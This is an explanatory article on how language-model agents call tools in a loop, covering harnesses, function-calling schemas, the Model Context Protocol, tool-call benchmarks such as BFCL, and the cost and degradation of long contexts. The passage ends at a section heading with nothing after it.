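# How language models use tools in a loop to complete tasks, and how that ability is measured

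## What a tool-using agent is

A tool-using agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then requests another. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Programmers use these agents to write and repair software, and agents can also answer research questions from the web, handle customer requests or operate ordinary applications through their screens. Researchers measure this ability by giving agents tasks whose outcomes they can check. Their main measure is the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long those tasks take a human expert.

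### What the model produces and what the harness adds

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. In *How coding agents work* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six integers and which the model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Each new token is added to the input before the model produces the next, so a page of prose or a working program comes out one token at a time.

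A language model outputs only text, so a command it writes to delete a directory does nothing until another program runs it. The model cannot look anything up either, because it has only the text in its input and what its parameters retain from training. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the consequences: factual errors on matters outside the training data, no access to current information, imprecise calculation and no dependable way to act on outside systems. The model also keeps nothing between requests, as Willison explains, so the software around it has to store the conversation and send all of it again each time.

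That software is the harness (some authors prefer "scaffold"). It sends text to the model, executes the actions the model requests and returns the results. Each function the harness offers, such as web search, a command line or a database query, is a tool. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments. Each result the harness sends back, including an error message, is an observation. The environment is everything the tools act on, such as a file system, a website or a simulated shop. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from instruction to stop.

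The harness can be a simple program. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for its command-line coding agent, describes the harness's part as "purely mechanical". If the model's output includes tool calls, the harness runs them and calls the model again. Each pass makes one call to the model, with the whole history as input. The history grows until it eventually reaches the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, points out that the window has to hold both the model's input and its output, and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The harness therefore also has to manage the space in the window.

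### The loop in code and in symbols

In pseudocode the whole arrangement takes about eight lines:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]
for step in 1, 2, ..., limit:
    output = model(history)
    history.append(output)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    observation = execute(the tool call in output)
    history.append(observation)
```

A working version is not much longer. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues build one in about 60 lines of Python. They report that an agent with the same design solves up to 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, only a few points below highly optimized agents. Their sample code calls GPT-5.1, so the figure comes from an earlier generation of models. The team had previously built a harness with many special-purpose tools. Its successor,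 *mini-SWE-agent*, offers only a command line. According to its description, more capable models made much of the earlier tooling unnecessary.

The harness also matters. Sean Goedecke, who tried to build a coding agent on GPT-3 in 2023, attributes most of the progress since then to better models, but he also sees large improvements in harnesses. Willison writes that a simple loop takes only a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work.

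Researchers state the loop in the notation of sequential decision-making. Let $g$ be the goal, together with the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness puts in front of it. Let $a_t$ be the model's action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows. The history before step $t$ is

$$h_t = (g, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

and each step consists of two draws:

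$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (x_{t+1}, o_t) \sim E(\cdot \mid x_t, a_t).$$

The first expression describes the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that assigns a probability to every possible next action given the history. The model samples one action from these probabilities, so two runs from the same goal can take different paths. The second expression describes the environment $E$, which is in some state $x_t$. The action may change that state, and the environment returns an observation. The harness then appends the action $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$ to the history, so that $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$.

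The history does not include the state $x_t$. An agent working on a project of ten thousand files may have read only two of them. The rest can affect its next action only through what those two reveal or what the model learned in training. In a survey of reasoning in agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for choosing actions when the full state is hidden.

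Papers use different notation for the context, but the loop works the same way. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from an observation and writes the context as $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, with the task implicit in it. *ReAcTree* (2025) writes the goal and the initial prompt separately.

A more substantial question is where to put the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought": it leaves the environment alone and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so influences later steps. Liu and colleagues give the reasoning a symbol of its own, $z_t$, and split the policy in two:

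$$\pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t) \cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

In their version the history also includes the earlier reasoning.

Yao and colleagues also measured what observations contribute, by comparing a model that could search Wikipedia between thoughts with the same model reasoning from memory. The model was PaLM-540B, which has long since been superseded. Searching raised accuracy at checking factual claims from 56.3% to 60.9%, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% on questions that combine several Wikipedia articles. The researchers labelled 50 wrong answers from each method on the multi-article questions by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with search. But searching introduced other errors. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures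 with search, and faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same step over and over, accounted for 47%.

### A repair, step by step

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a short example run in the documentation for its agent software. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a code file. The table separates the text the model wrote from the text the harness supplied.

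| Step | Written by the model | Supplied by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | The goal $g$: instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request |
| 1 | $a_1$: a call to run the tests with the command `npm test` | $o_1$: the output of the tests, with three failures |
| 2 | $a_2$: calls to read `auth.ts` and the test file `auth.test.ts` | $o_2$: the contents of both files |
| 3 | $a_3$: a call to edit `auth.ts`, then a call to run the tests again | $o_3$: the results of both calls, with all three tests passing |
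| 4 | $a_4$: a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call | Nothing more: the loop ends |

The harness supplied the text in the right-hand column but wrote little of it. The request came from the user, the failure messages from the test program, and the code from the disk. The repair is in the left-hand column because the model wrote the new lines of code as an argument to the editing tool, which the harness then used to put them into the file. Steps 2 and 3 show that a single action can include several tool calls.

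Before step 1, the model had no information about which tests failed or why. It received the error messages in $o_1$ and the code that caused them in $o_2$. It needed both to produce a specific correction.

The run ended because $a_4$ contained no tool call. The harness did not verify that the bug was gone, and it would have stopped the same way if the model had reported success without rerunning the tests. The test output in $o_3$ is the evidence for the model's final sentence. GitHub's own agent distinguishes the end of the loop from completion of the task, emitting one signal whenever the loop ends and a separate, optional one when the model marks the task as complete. A limit can also end a run early. Anthropic notes that a cap of two passes would have stopped this run before the edit.

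### Which systems count as agents

The word "agent" was a source of confusion long before language models. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quotes a complaint from 1994 that researchers in the field could not agree on what an agent was. Willison had avoided the term for years and had once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. In September 2025 he settled on one sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

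His main reason is practical. Jargon helps only when speaker and listener mean the same thing by it, and people who build these systems had largely converged on this meaning. It also matches the software, because many model providers' interfaces already let a model request an action, have the harness execute it and feed the result back. The words "to achieve a goal" imply that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal and decided against it, since in some systems another model does. To those who insist that an agent must have memory, he answers that the earlier steps of the conversation already serve as short-term memory, and that more tools can provide the long-term kind. He kept the definition in a later guide, *What is agentic engineering?*

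Even builders often call the harness itself "the agent". In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Sebastian Raschka says he uses the two words almost interchangeably, but he strictly defines the agent as the decision loop that the model drives and the harness as the software around it. The strict usage is more helpful for reading test results, because the same model in two different harnesses makes two different agents, and their scores can differ.

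The definition leaves out programs that call a model several times in a fixed order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, calls such a program a workflow. A workflow's code sets the steps, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and the use of tools. One of the guide's examples is a program that has a model write an outline, checks the outline against set criteria, and then has the model write the document. A workflow for the repair above might run the tests, send the output and `auth.ts` to a model, apply the correction, and run the tests again. That would be enough if the fault were in `auth.ts`. If it were in another file, the workflow could open that file only if its programmer had planned for that case, while an agent could request the file itself.

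This freedom tends to make agents slower and more expensive, and an early mistake can compound over later steps. Anthropic recommends a single model call for many applications, workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable handling, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. The boundary between workflows and agents is not always sharp. In one of the guide's workflows, a central model divides the task and hands out the pieces, so the programmer fixes the overall structure and the model chooses the subtasks.

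Other definitions require more independence. Some of Anthropic's customers use the word only for fully autonomous systems that operate over extended periods. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likes to describe agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently", a phrase that Willison cites as a cause of confusion. Willison's least favourite definition treats agents as replacements for human staff. He objects that a program, unlike a person, cannot be accountable for a decision. The loop definition does not require any minimum level of autonomy. A coding agent that needs a person's approval for every command runs the same loop as one that works unattended overnight, and if the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as an observation.

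### From WebGPT to coding agents

Each of the early systems contributed a recognizable part of the loop. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. Browsing ended when the model issued a stop command or reached a limit, but each step began with a fresh context containing only a written summary of the state so far. *ReAct* (Yao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could alternate reasoning and actions with no extra training, from one to six worked examples in its prompt. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text, while software paused generation at each call and inserted the result. The tests allowed at most one call per input, partly to keep the model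 from calling tools endlessly, so Toolformer was not yet an agent in Willison's sense. Developers at that time had to ask for tool calls in the prompt and extract them from ordinary prose, as Goedecke did. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced models trained to recognize when a function was needed and to produce its arguments in a standard format. Willison, in a blog note titled *OpenAI*, described the feature at the time as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with the Codex command-line program in April. Agents that write code, run it and read the errors have since become the main way programmers work with AI coding tools.

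## How a model calls a tool

In the function-calling format that OpenAI introduced in 2023, a developer describes each function in a schema that gives the function's name, purpose and arguments in a form software can check. The model then writes a request that fits one of the schemas. Most agents still call tools this way, although some now write their calls as program code.

### One call from start to finish

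In the first step of the repair example, the agent ran the project's tests with the command `npm test`. A harness could offer the command line to the model with the following schema in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "description": "Run a command in the project folder and return its output.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
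      "command": {"type": "string"},
      "timeout_seconds": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

The description is ordinary prose, and the model has little else to go on when it chooses between this tool and another. The `parameters` part lists two arguments: a piece of text, which every call must include, and an optional whole number that limits how long the command may run. To start the tests, the model writes:

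```json
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "npm test", "timeout_seconds": 120}}
```

Before the model can write that call, software has to merge the instructions, schemas and messages into a single text, following rules called the model's chat template. A typical template puts the schemas near the beginning, adds instructions on how to write a call, and marks the boundaries between messages with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for that purpose. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, also has a special token that opens a tool call. When the model produces it, the software treats the text that follows as a call rather than an answer to the user.

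Model families mark their tool calls differently, so each format needs its own parser, the code that extracts the tool name and arguments. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used parsers built into vLLM, a program for running models, but found no description of the format used by one family, Velvet.

The layout of the context also affects how well a model calls tools. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, gave three Qwen models the same conversation histories in two layouts. One layout used the model's own template, which marks each turn as a separate message, and the other put the whole history into a single user message. Using the template raised scores by about 6–8% on conversations with several user turns.

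After parsing the call, the harness checks that a tool named `run_command` exists, that the required argument is present, and that each value has the right type. It may also ask the user for permission. Then it runs `npm test` and appends the output to the history as the result of that call. If the model had written "two minutes" as the time limit, the harness could return an error message, and the model could correct the call on the next pass.

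Constrained decoding prevents that kind of mistake while the model is still writing. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and blocks the rest. Let $s$ be the text of the call so far, $V$ the vocabulary and $p(v \mid s)$ the model's probability for token $v$. Let $m(s,v)$ be 1 if some valid call begins with $s$ followed by $v$, and 0 otherwise. The software then samples from

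$$p'(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)\, m(s,v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u \mid s)\, m(s,u)}.$$

After `"timeout_seconds":`, a quotation mark gets probability zero because it would begin text where the schema requires a number. The digits keep their relative probabilities. A call that the model finishes under this constraint always fits the schema, but it can still be wrong. For example, the misspelled command `npm tset` fits a schema that only requires the command to be text.

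One response can contain several calls, as when the repair agent requested two files at once. The harness can run them in parallel and return each result with its call's identifier, which saves a pass through the model for every extra call. This works only if the calls don't depend on each other. The agent could not have requested its edit together with the files because it had not yet seen the code. Some models also fail to issue every call when a task needs many. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required call when a task needed up to 70, but did so in 75% of cases with 72 calls and in none with 100. GPT-5.6-Sol still issued every call at 100.

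### Calls written as code

A harness can also present its tools as functions in a programming language and let the model write a short program that calls them. Suppose the repair agent wanted to run only those tests that mention `auth`:

```python
for path in find_files("*.test.ts"):
    if "auth" in read_file(path):
        print(run_command("npm test -- " + path))
```

The harness runs the program, ideally in isolation, and returns whatever the program prints. The program passes the files directly from one function to the next, so only the test results enter the model's context. With JSON calls, the model would need one pass to list the files, another to read them and a third to start the right tests, and the contents of every file would enter its context.

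Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, gave the name CodeAct to calling tools by writing code, and compared it with calls in JSON and in plain text on 17 models. They wrote 82 tasks that typically need several tools, and allowed up to ten turns for each. Code gave the best success rate for 12 of the models. The strongest model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average. On simple tasks with a single call, where loops and variables don't help, code came first for only eight of the 17 models. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to training data, which contains far more ordinary code than any special calling format.

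Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison on 14 newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool calls. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 19.7 to 26.9 points lower with code. All three wrote a backslash and the letter n where the program needed a line break, so any program longer than one line failed to run. Code's average over all 14 models was therefore slightly below JSON's, at 77.0% against 78.6%. Without those three models, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

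The results for chains of dependent calls are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Code led by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, but over chains of all lengths it did better for six models, the same for one and worse for seven. It took about half the time for most models. However, the functions in the test only returned their arguments. In one sample task, the model had to pass the circumference of a circle to a second function, but the first function never computed it, so the model's program did the calculation itself. The test therefore measures whether a model can write a correct chain of calls, but not how well real results are passed from one tool to another, which is the main attraction of code. The evidence for that is still the 2024 study, which used much older models.

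JSON uses fewer tokens than code for small jobs, because instructions for writing code take up extra space in the prompt. Patel and colleagues put the break-even point at about 26 parallel calls. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535.

### The Model Context Protocol

Schemas describe tools to a model, but developers still have to connect each tool to each harness. Without a common standard, connecting ten harnesses to a hundred services could take up to a thousand separate connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, each harness and each service needs only one interface. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, an article for the foundation that now hosts the protocol, McCaffrey (2026) calls MCP the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

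A service joins by running an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists what a server can offer: tools, resources (data that an application can read, such as files) and prompts (ready-made message templates). The harness contains an MCP client, which requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. The harness places these in the context like any other tools. When the model calls one, the client forwards the request. If the command line from the repair example sat behind an MCP server, the core of the client's message would be:

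```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "npm test"}}}
```

The `id` lets the client match the server's reply to the request. The model does not communicate with the server and writes the same kind of call as before.

The current version of the protocol, announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), removes the session that client and server used to open before exchanging requests. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something between calls can return an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If a tool needs the user to confirm something, such as deleting data, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the user's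 answer attached. The new version also deprecates sampling, an older feature through which a server could request text from the client's model.

The same announcement reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits. This indicates wide adoption, but it isn't a count of users, because automated systems download such packages repeatedly.

Anthropic no longer owns the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On December 9, 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP among its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI co-founded the new foundation, and its press material names David Nalley as chair of the governing board. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol* says the project's governance model will not change and its maintainers will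 still be responsible for prioritizing community input.

### Hundreds of tools

MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to more tools than it can use well. Every schema takes up space in the context window, and the harness resends all of them on each pass. If schemas average 200 tokens, 300 tools take up 60,000 tokens before the user types anything. The model also has to pick the right tool from a longer list, in which several may have similar descriptions.

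Tool search leaves most schemas out of the context. The model gets one extra tool, which takes a description of an action, such as "send an invoice", and returns the few schemas that match. At the same average size, five matching schemas take 1,000 tokens, compared with 60,000 for the full set, but the search requires an extra pass through the model. The idea is older than MCP. Hu and colleagues recount that AnyTool narrowed the choice by searching a large library of tools level by level, and that Gorilla combined retrieval with training so that a model could follow current documentation when an interface changed.

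Searching for tool definitions saves tokens, but it does not automatically improve accuracy. Patel and colleagues gave 14 models 31 tasks, first with only the relevant schemas and then with 128, most of them decoys from unrelated fields. With JSON calls and every provided schema in context, average accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 81.3%. When the models had to find the definitions in a file system, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 22.4%, and every model did worse. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 90.3% to 41.9%.

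That arrangement was a reference point for the experiment, not a search product, and a good index may do far better than browsing files. Decoys from unrelated fields are also easier to reject than near-duplicates. Still, the result suggests that recent models can handle a full list of a hundred or so clearly different tools, and that cost is the better reason to shorten it. Caching also reduces that cost. The July version of MCP returns tool lists in a fixed order, so a model provider can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of the prompt hasn't changed. But the schemas still occupy the context window, so caching doesn't help an agent that is running out of room.

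### Whether to call at all

A model with tools in its context can also answer directly, and often should. In the basic loop, the model makes this choice by generating its next token, which either opens a tool call or begins ordinary text, and there is no separate step for deciding.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced this choice to a single direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They worked mainly on Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and built pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. Asking the model to "write" a function led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function led to a text answer. They kept 500 such pairs, using 300 to find the direction and 200 to test it.

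Let $h(x)$ be the activation at layer 24, at the last position of prompt $x$. The tool-call vector is the average difference within the 300 pairs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h(x_i^{\text{write}}) - h(x_i^{\text{discuss}})\right].$$

The intervention adds $\mu$ to that one activation or subtracts it, then lets the model continue. On the test pairs, adding $\mu$ turned every text answer into a tool call, and subtracting it turned every tool call into a text answer. On the "discuss" prompts, adding $\mu$ raised the raw score of the token that opens a call from 25.1 to 32.5, about the same as on the unaltered "write" prompts.

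The same direction, rescaled for each kind of task, also switched every decision in requests for web searches, database queries and emails. It had less effect in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns that would otherwise have been text, and subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of the calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of these decisions. On requests that only implied a need for a tool, subtraction suppressed 93.1% of calls.

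The evidence mostly suggests that the model calls the tool by default and that "discuss" suppresses the call, rather than that "write" triggers it. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests to discuss or analyze. When Gong and colleagues removed the instructions on how to format a call, the probability fell almost to zero for both. With only those instructions, and no role description or schema, it was close to 1 for both. When they switched off the five internal features, out of 655,360, that contributed most to the suppression, the model made calls on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts. Developers can therefore affect how often a model calls a tool by changing the formatting instructions, which seem to concern only syntax.

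Gong and colleagues found corresponding vectors in six other models: two more Qwen3 models, two Qwen3.5 models, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Granite-3.3-8B. The effect carried over least well in Granite, where the vector switched 43.0% of decisions in the new kinds of task and suppressed 35.5% of calls on requests without a command.

The researchers got the 100% figures from pairs they had selected because changing the verb already reversed the model's choice, so the figures overstate the effect on requests in general. All seven models are small by current standards. The study also covers only the first token of a response, but many agents reason at length before calling a tool and may make the decision during that reasoning. It does not cover whether the model picks the right tool or fills in the right arguments.

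### Errors and the Berkeley leaderboard

A call can go wrong in four basic ways. The table gives an example of each from a repair job, with the method BFCL uses to detect it.

| Error | Example | How BFCL detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Searching the web for the contents of `auth.ts` | The function name differs from the reference |
| Wrong argument | Reading `auth.js` instead of `auth.ts` | A value or its type differs from the reference |
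| Needless call | Running the tests when the user only asked what `npm test` does | Tasks with no suitable tool, where any call is an error |
| Missing call | Reading the code but not the test file | A required call is absent |

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) designed *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark that can score calls to thousands of functions without running them. The scorer parses each call into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the function and its arguments, and compares it with the reference. It allows differences in formatting and argument order but checks types strictly, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains. In conversations with several turns, more than one sequence of calls can be right, so the scorer runs the calls on a simulated system and compares the system's state with the expected one after each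 turn. Version 3 had 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn tests, according to *LoopTool* (2025). Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, as EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* describes.

Patel and colleagues used 309 single-turn tasks from version 4, each requiring at least one call. The table shows some of their results, which have a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points.

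| Model | JSON calls | Calls as code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |

The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored higher than both GPT-5.6 models with JSON calls, but this doesn't show that it is the better agent. Scores on single calls no longer track general ability, and differences in these scores may reflect small formatting habits as much as competence.

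Multi-turn tasks are harder, at least for small models. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 88.5% on the synthetic single-turn tasks, 79.3% on those contributed by real users, and 22.7% on multi-turn tasks. One difficulty is that the necessary function may be unavailable, and a model may wrongly call a different one. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), the small open model Gemma 4 E4B initially solved none of the tasks with a missing function, and 15.6% after further training. A version of Qwen3-4B improved from 11.7% to 31.7%.

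Scores also depend on choices that many papers don't report. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that the random seed alone could shift multi-turn results by about 3%. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the context added 2–5%. For Qwen3-4B, adding a few lines to the system prompt helped as much as reinforcement learning typically does.

Three experts who reviewed 200 BFCL v4 runs by the model MiniMax-M2.7 disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*). In a closer look at 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures came from a mismatch in the simulated system's state. Some were real failures, where the agent had skipped a necessary action, but others were caused by punctuation or details irrelevant to the request. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe the BFCL scorer they audited as deterministic, with no language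 model acting as judge. Patel and colleagues nevertheless attribute the 20% disagreement to a mode that uses such a judge, and argue that their own scoring avoids it. The state mismatches arose in multi-turn tasks, which Patel's subset leaves out, so the scoring error rate for single calls could be lower.

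## What comes back from a tool and how the model keeps track of it

The harness determines how much of a tool's output to include in each observation and, as the run gets longer, how much earlier material to keep. Both choices affect the run's cost and its chance of success.

### From tool output to observation

In the repair example, the harness could append the whole output of `npm test` to the history because a report on three failed tests is short. But the tests in a large project can print thousands of lines, and displaying a single log file could fill the context window. Harnesses therefore truncate long outputs or return them a page at a time.

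The best-known experiments on these choices used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a set of commands for viewing, searching and editing code, then changed one part at a time and tested each version on 300 tasks from SWE-bench. The full design solved 18.0% of them.

| Part of the interface | Full design (18.0%) | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a file | 100 lines at a time | 30 lines: 14.3%; whole file: 12.7% |
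| Searching | One list of up to 50 matches | One match at a time: 12.0%; no search commands: 15.7% |
| Editing | Rejects edits that cause syntax errors | Accepts every edit: 15.0%; no edit command: 10.3% |
| Old observations | Last five in full, the rest cut to one line each | All in full: 15.0% |

A gap of three percentage points is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance. The same group's later harness also did well with only a command line. But the causes of the failures still matter. When the search tool showed one match at a time, the agent tended to step through every match, sometimes until it ran out of money or context. When a search found more than 50 matches, the full design returned none of them and suggested a narrower query.

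The editing result shows how an error message can change the next action. SWE-agent checked each edit for syntax errors before applying it, and if it found one, it discarded the edit and returned the error with the affected lines. Without that check, the broken code stayed in the file, and the agent often edited the same lines repeatedly. An error message that includes the line and the fault makes the right correction more likely than one that reports only a failure. SWE-agent also replaced empty output with a message that the command had succeeded and printed nothing, since empty output could mean either success or failure.

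Even with good messages, the model did not always recover from a rejected edit. On the full benchmark, about half of the runs included at least one rejected edit. An attempt at editing eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once one edit had failed. Part of that drop is probably because hard edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

With paging, the model may mistake the first page for the complete result. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent that had to find every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. A line stating how much remains makes this mistake less likely. SWE-agent's file viewer, for example, printed the number of lines above and below the visible part.

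### The cost of re-reading

The harness sends the whole history with every call, so the model processes early observations many times. Suppose a run starts with $b$ tokens and each step adds $k$ more, counting both the tool call and its observation. Call $i$ then has an input of $b + (i-1)k$ tokens, and $n$ calls process

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[b+(i-1)k\right] = nb + \frac{k\,n(n-1)}{2}.$$

With $b = 5{,}000$, $k = 2{,}000$ and $n = 50$, the total is 2.7 million tokens, although the last call's input is only 103,000. Doubling the number of steps to 100 would raise the total to 10.4 million, nearly four times as many, because of the squared term.

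Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the input for the 50-step run would cost $21.60 at the full rate. Caching reduces this cost. A model's computation for a token depends only on the tokens before it, so a provider can store the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), reused tokens can cost about a tenth of the standard price, and caching can cut the wait for a response by up to 80%.

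In the example, only 103,000 of the 2.7 million tokens are new. If the rest cost a tenth as much and storage is free, the input costs about $2.90. Real savings are smaller, partly because output tokens cost extra and some providers charge for storing the cache. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% over 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cached text must also match the start of the new prompt exactly, so if a harness puts the current time at the top of each prompt, the model has to process everything after it again.

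### Performance as the context fills

Caching makes a long history cheaper, but it doesn't prevent "context rot", the term researchers use for the decline in performance with longer contexts. Zeng and colleagues measured it with 15 tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same and added courses, announcements and messages to the environment. The length in the table is the number of tokens an agent would need to read to see all the relevant data. Each score is the share of 75 runs that succeeded.

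| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Longer text only partly explains this decline. A bigger environment also has more records to process and more chances to miss one. In addition, Claude Opus 4.5's window held only 200,000 tokens, so the harness dropped the oldest material in the longest runs. Some failures suggest that the models lost track of what they had read. One agent correctly retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Others forgot an instruction to keep a file's column names. Beyond 96K, the amount that most models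 read also stopped growing, even though more material was available.

Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3% on a test with eight similar items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores still fall as the text gets longer on tests that require work across all of it. On GraphWalks, where a model must trace connections through a large network described in its prompt, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to the website Agentpedia. Both tests supply the text all at once, so neither measures how well an agent handles a history it has built up itself.

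A model may also stop long before its context window is full. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models on difficult research questions. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts hard to find on the web, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer with low confidence. Such endings became more common as failed searches accumulated in the context. Prompting the model to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

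Other results suggest that length is not the main cause. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models sequences of simple operations, such as updates to account balances. Shortening the history made accuracy fall faster as the number of operations grew, and putting all the operations into one message did not clearly change the rate of decline. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps matters more than the amount of text. However, the models were old or small, and the shortened history left out some of their earlier work, so the experiment partly measures the harm done by removing that work. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that the type of content matters too, since models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, even at the same total length.

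### Clearing old observations

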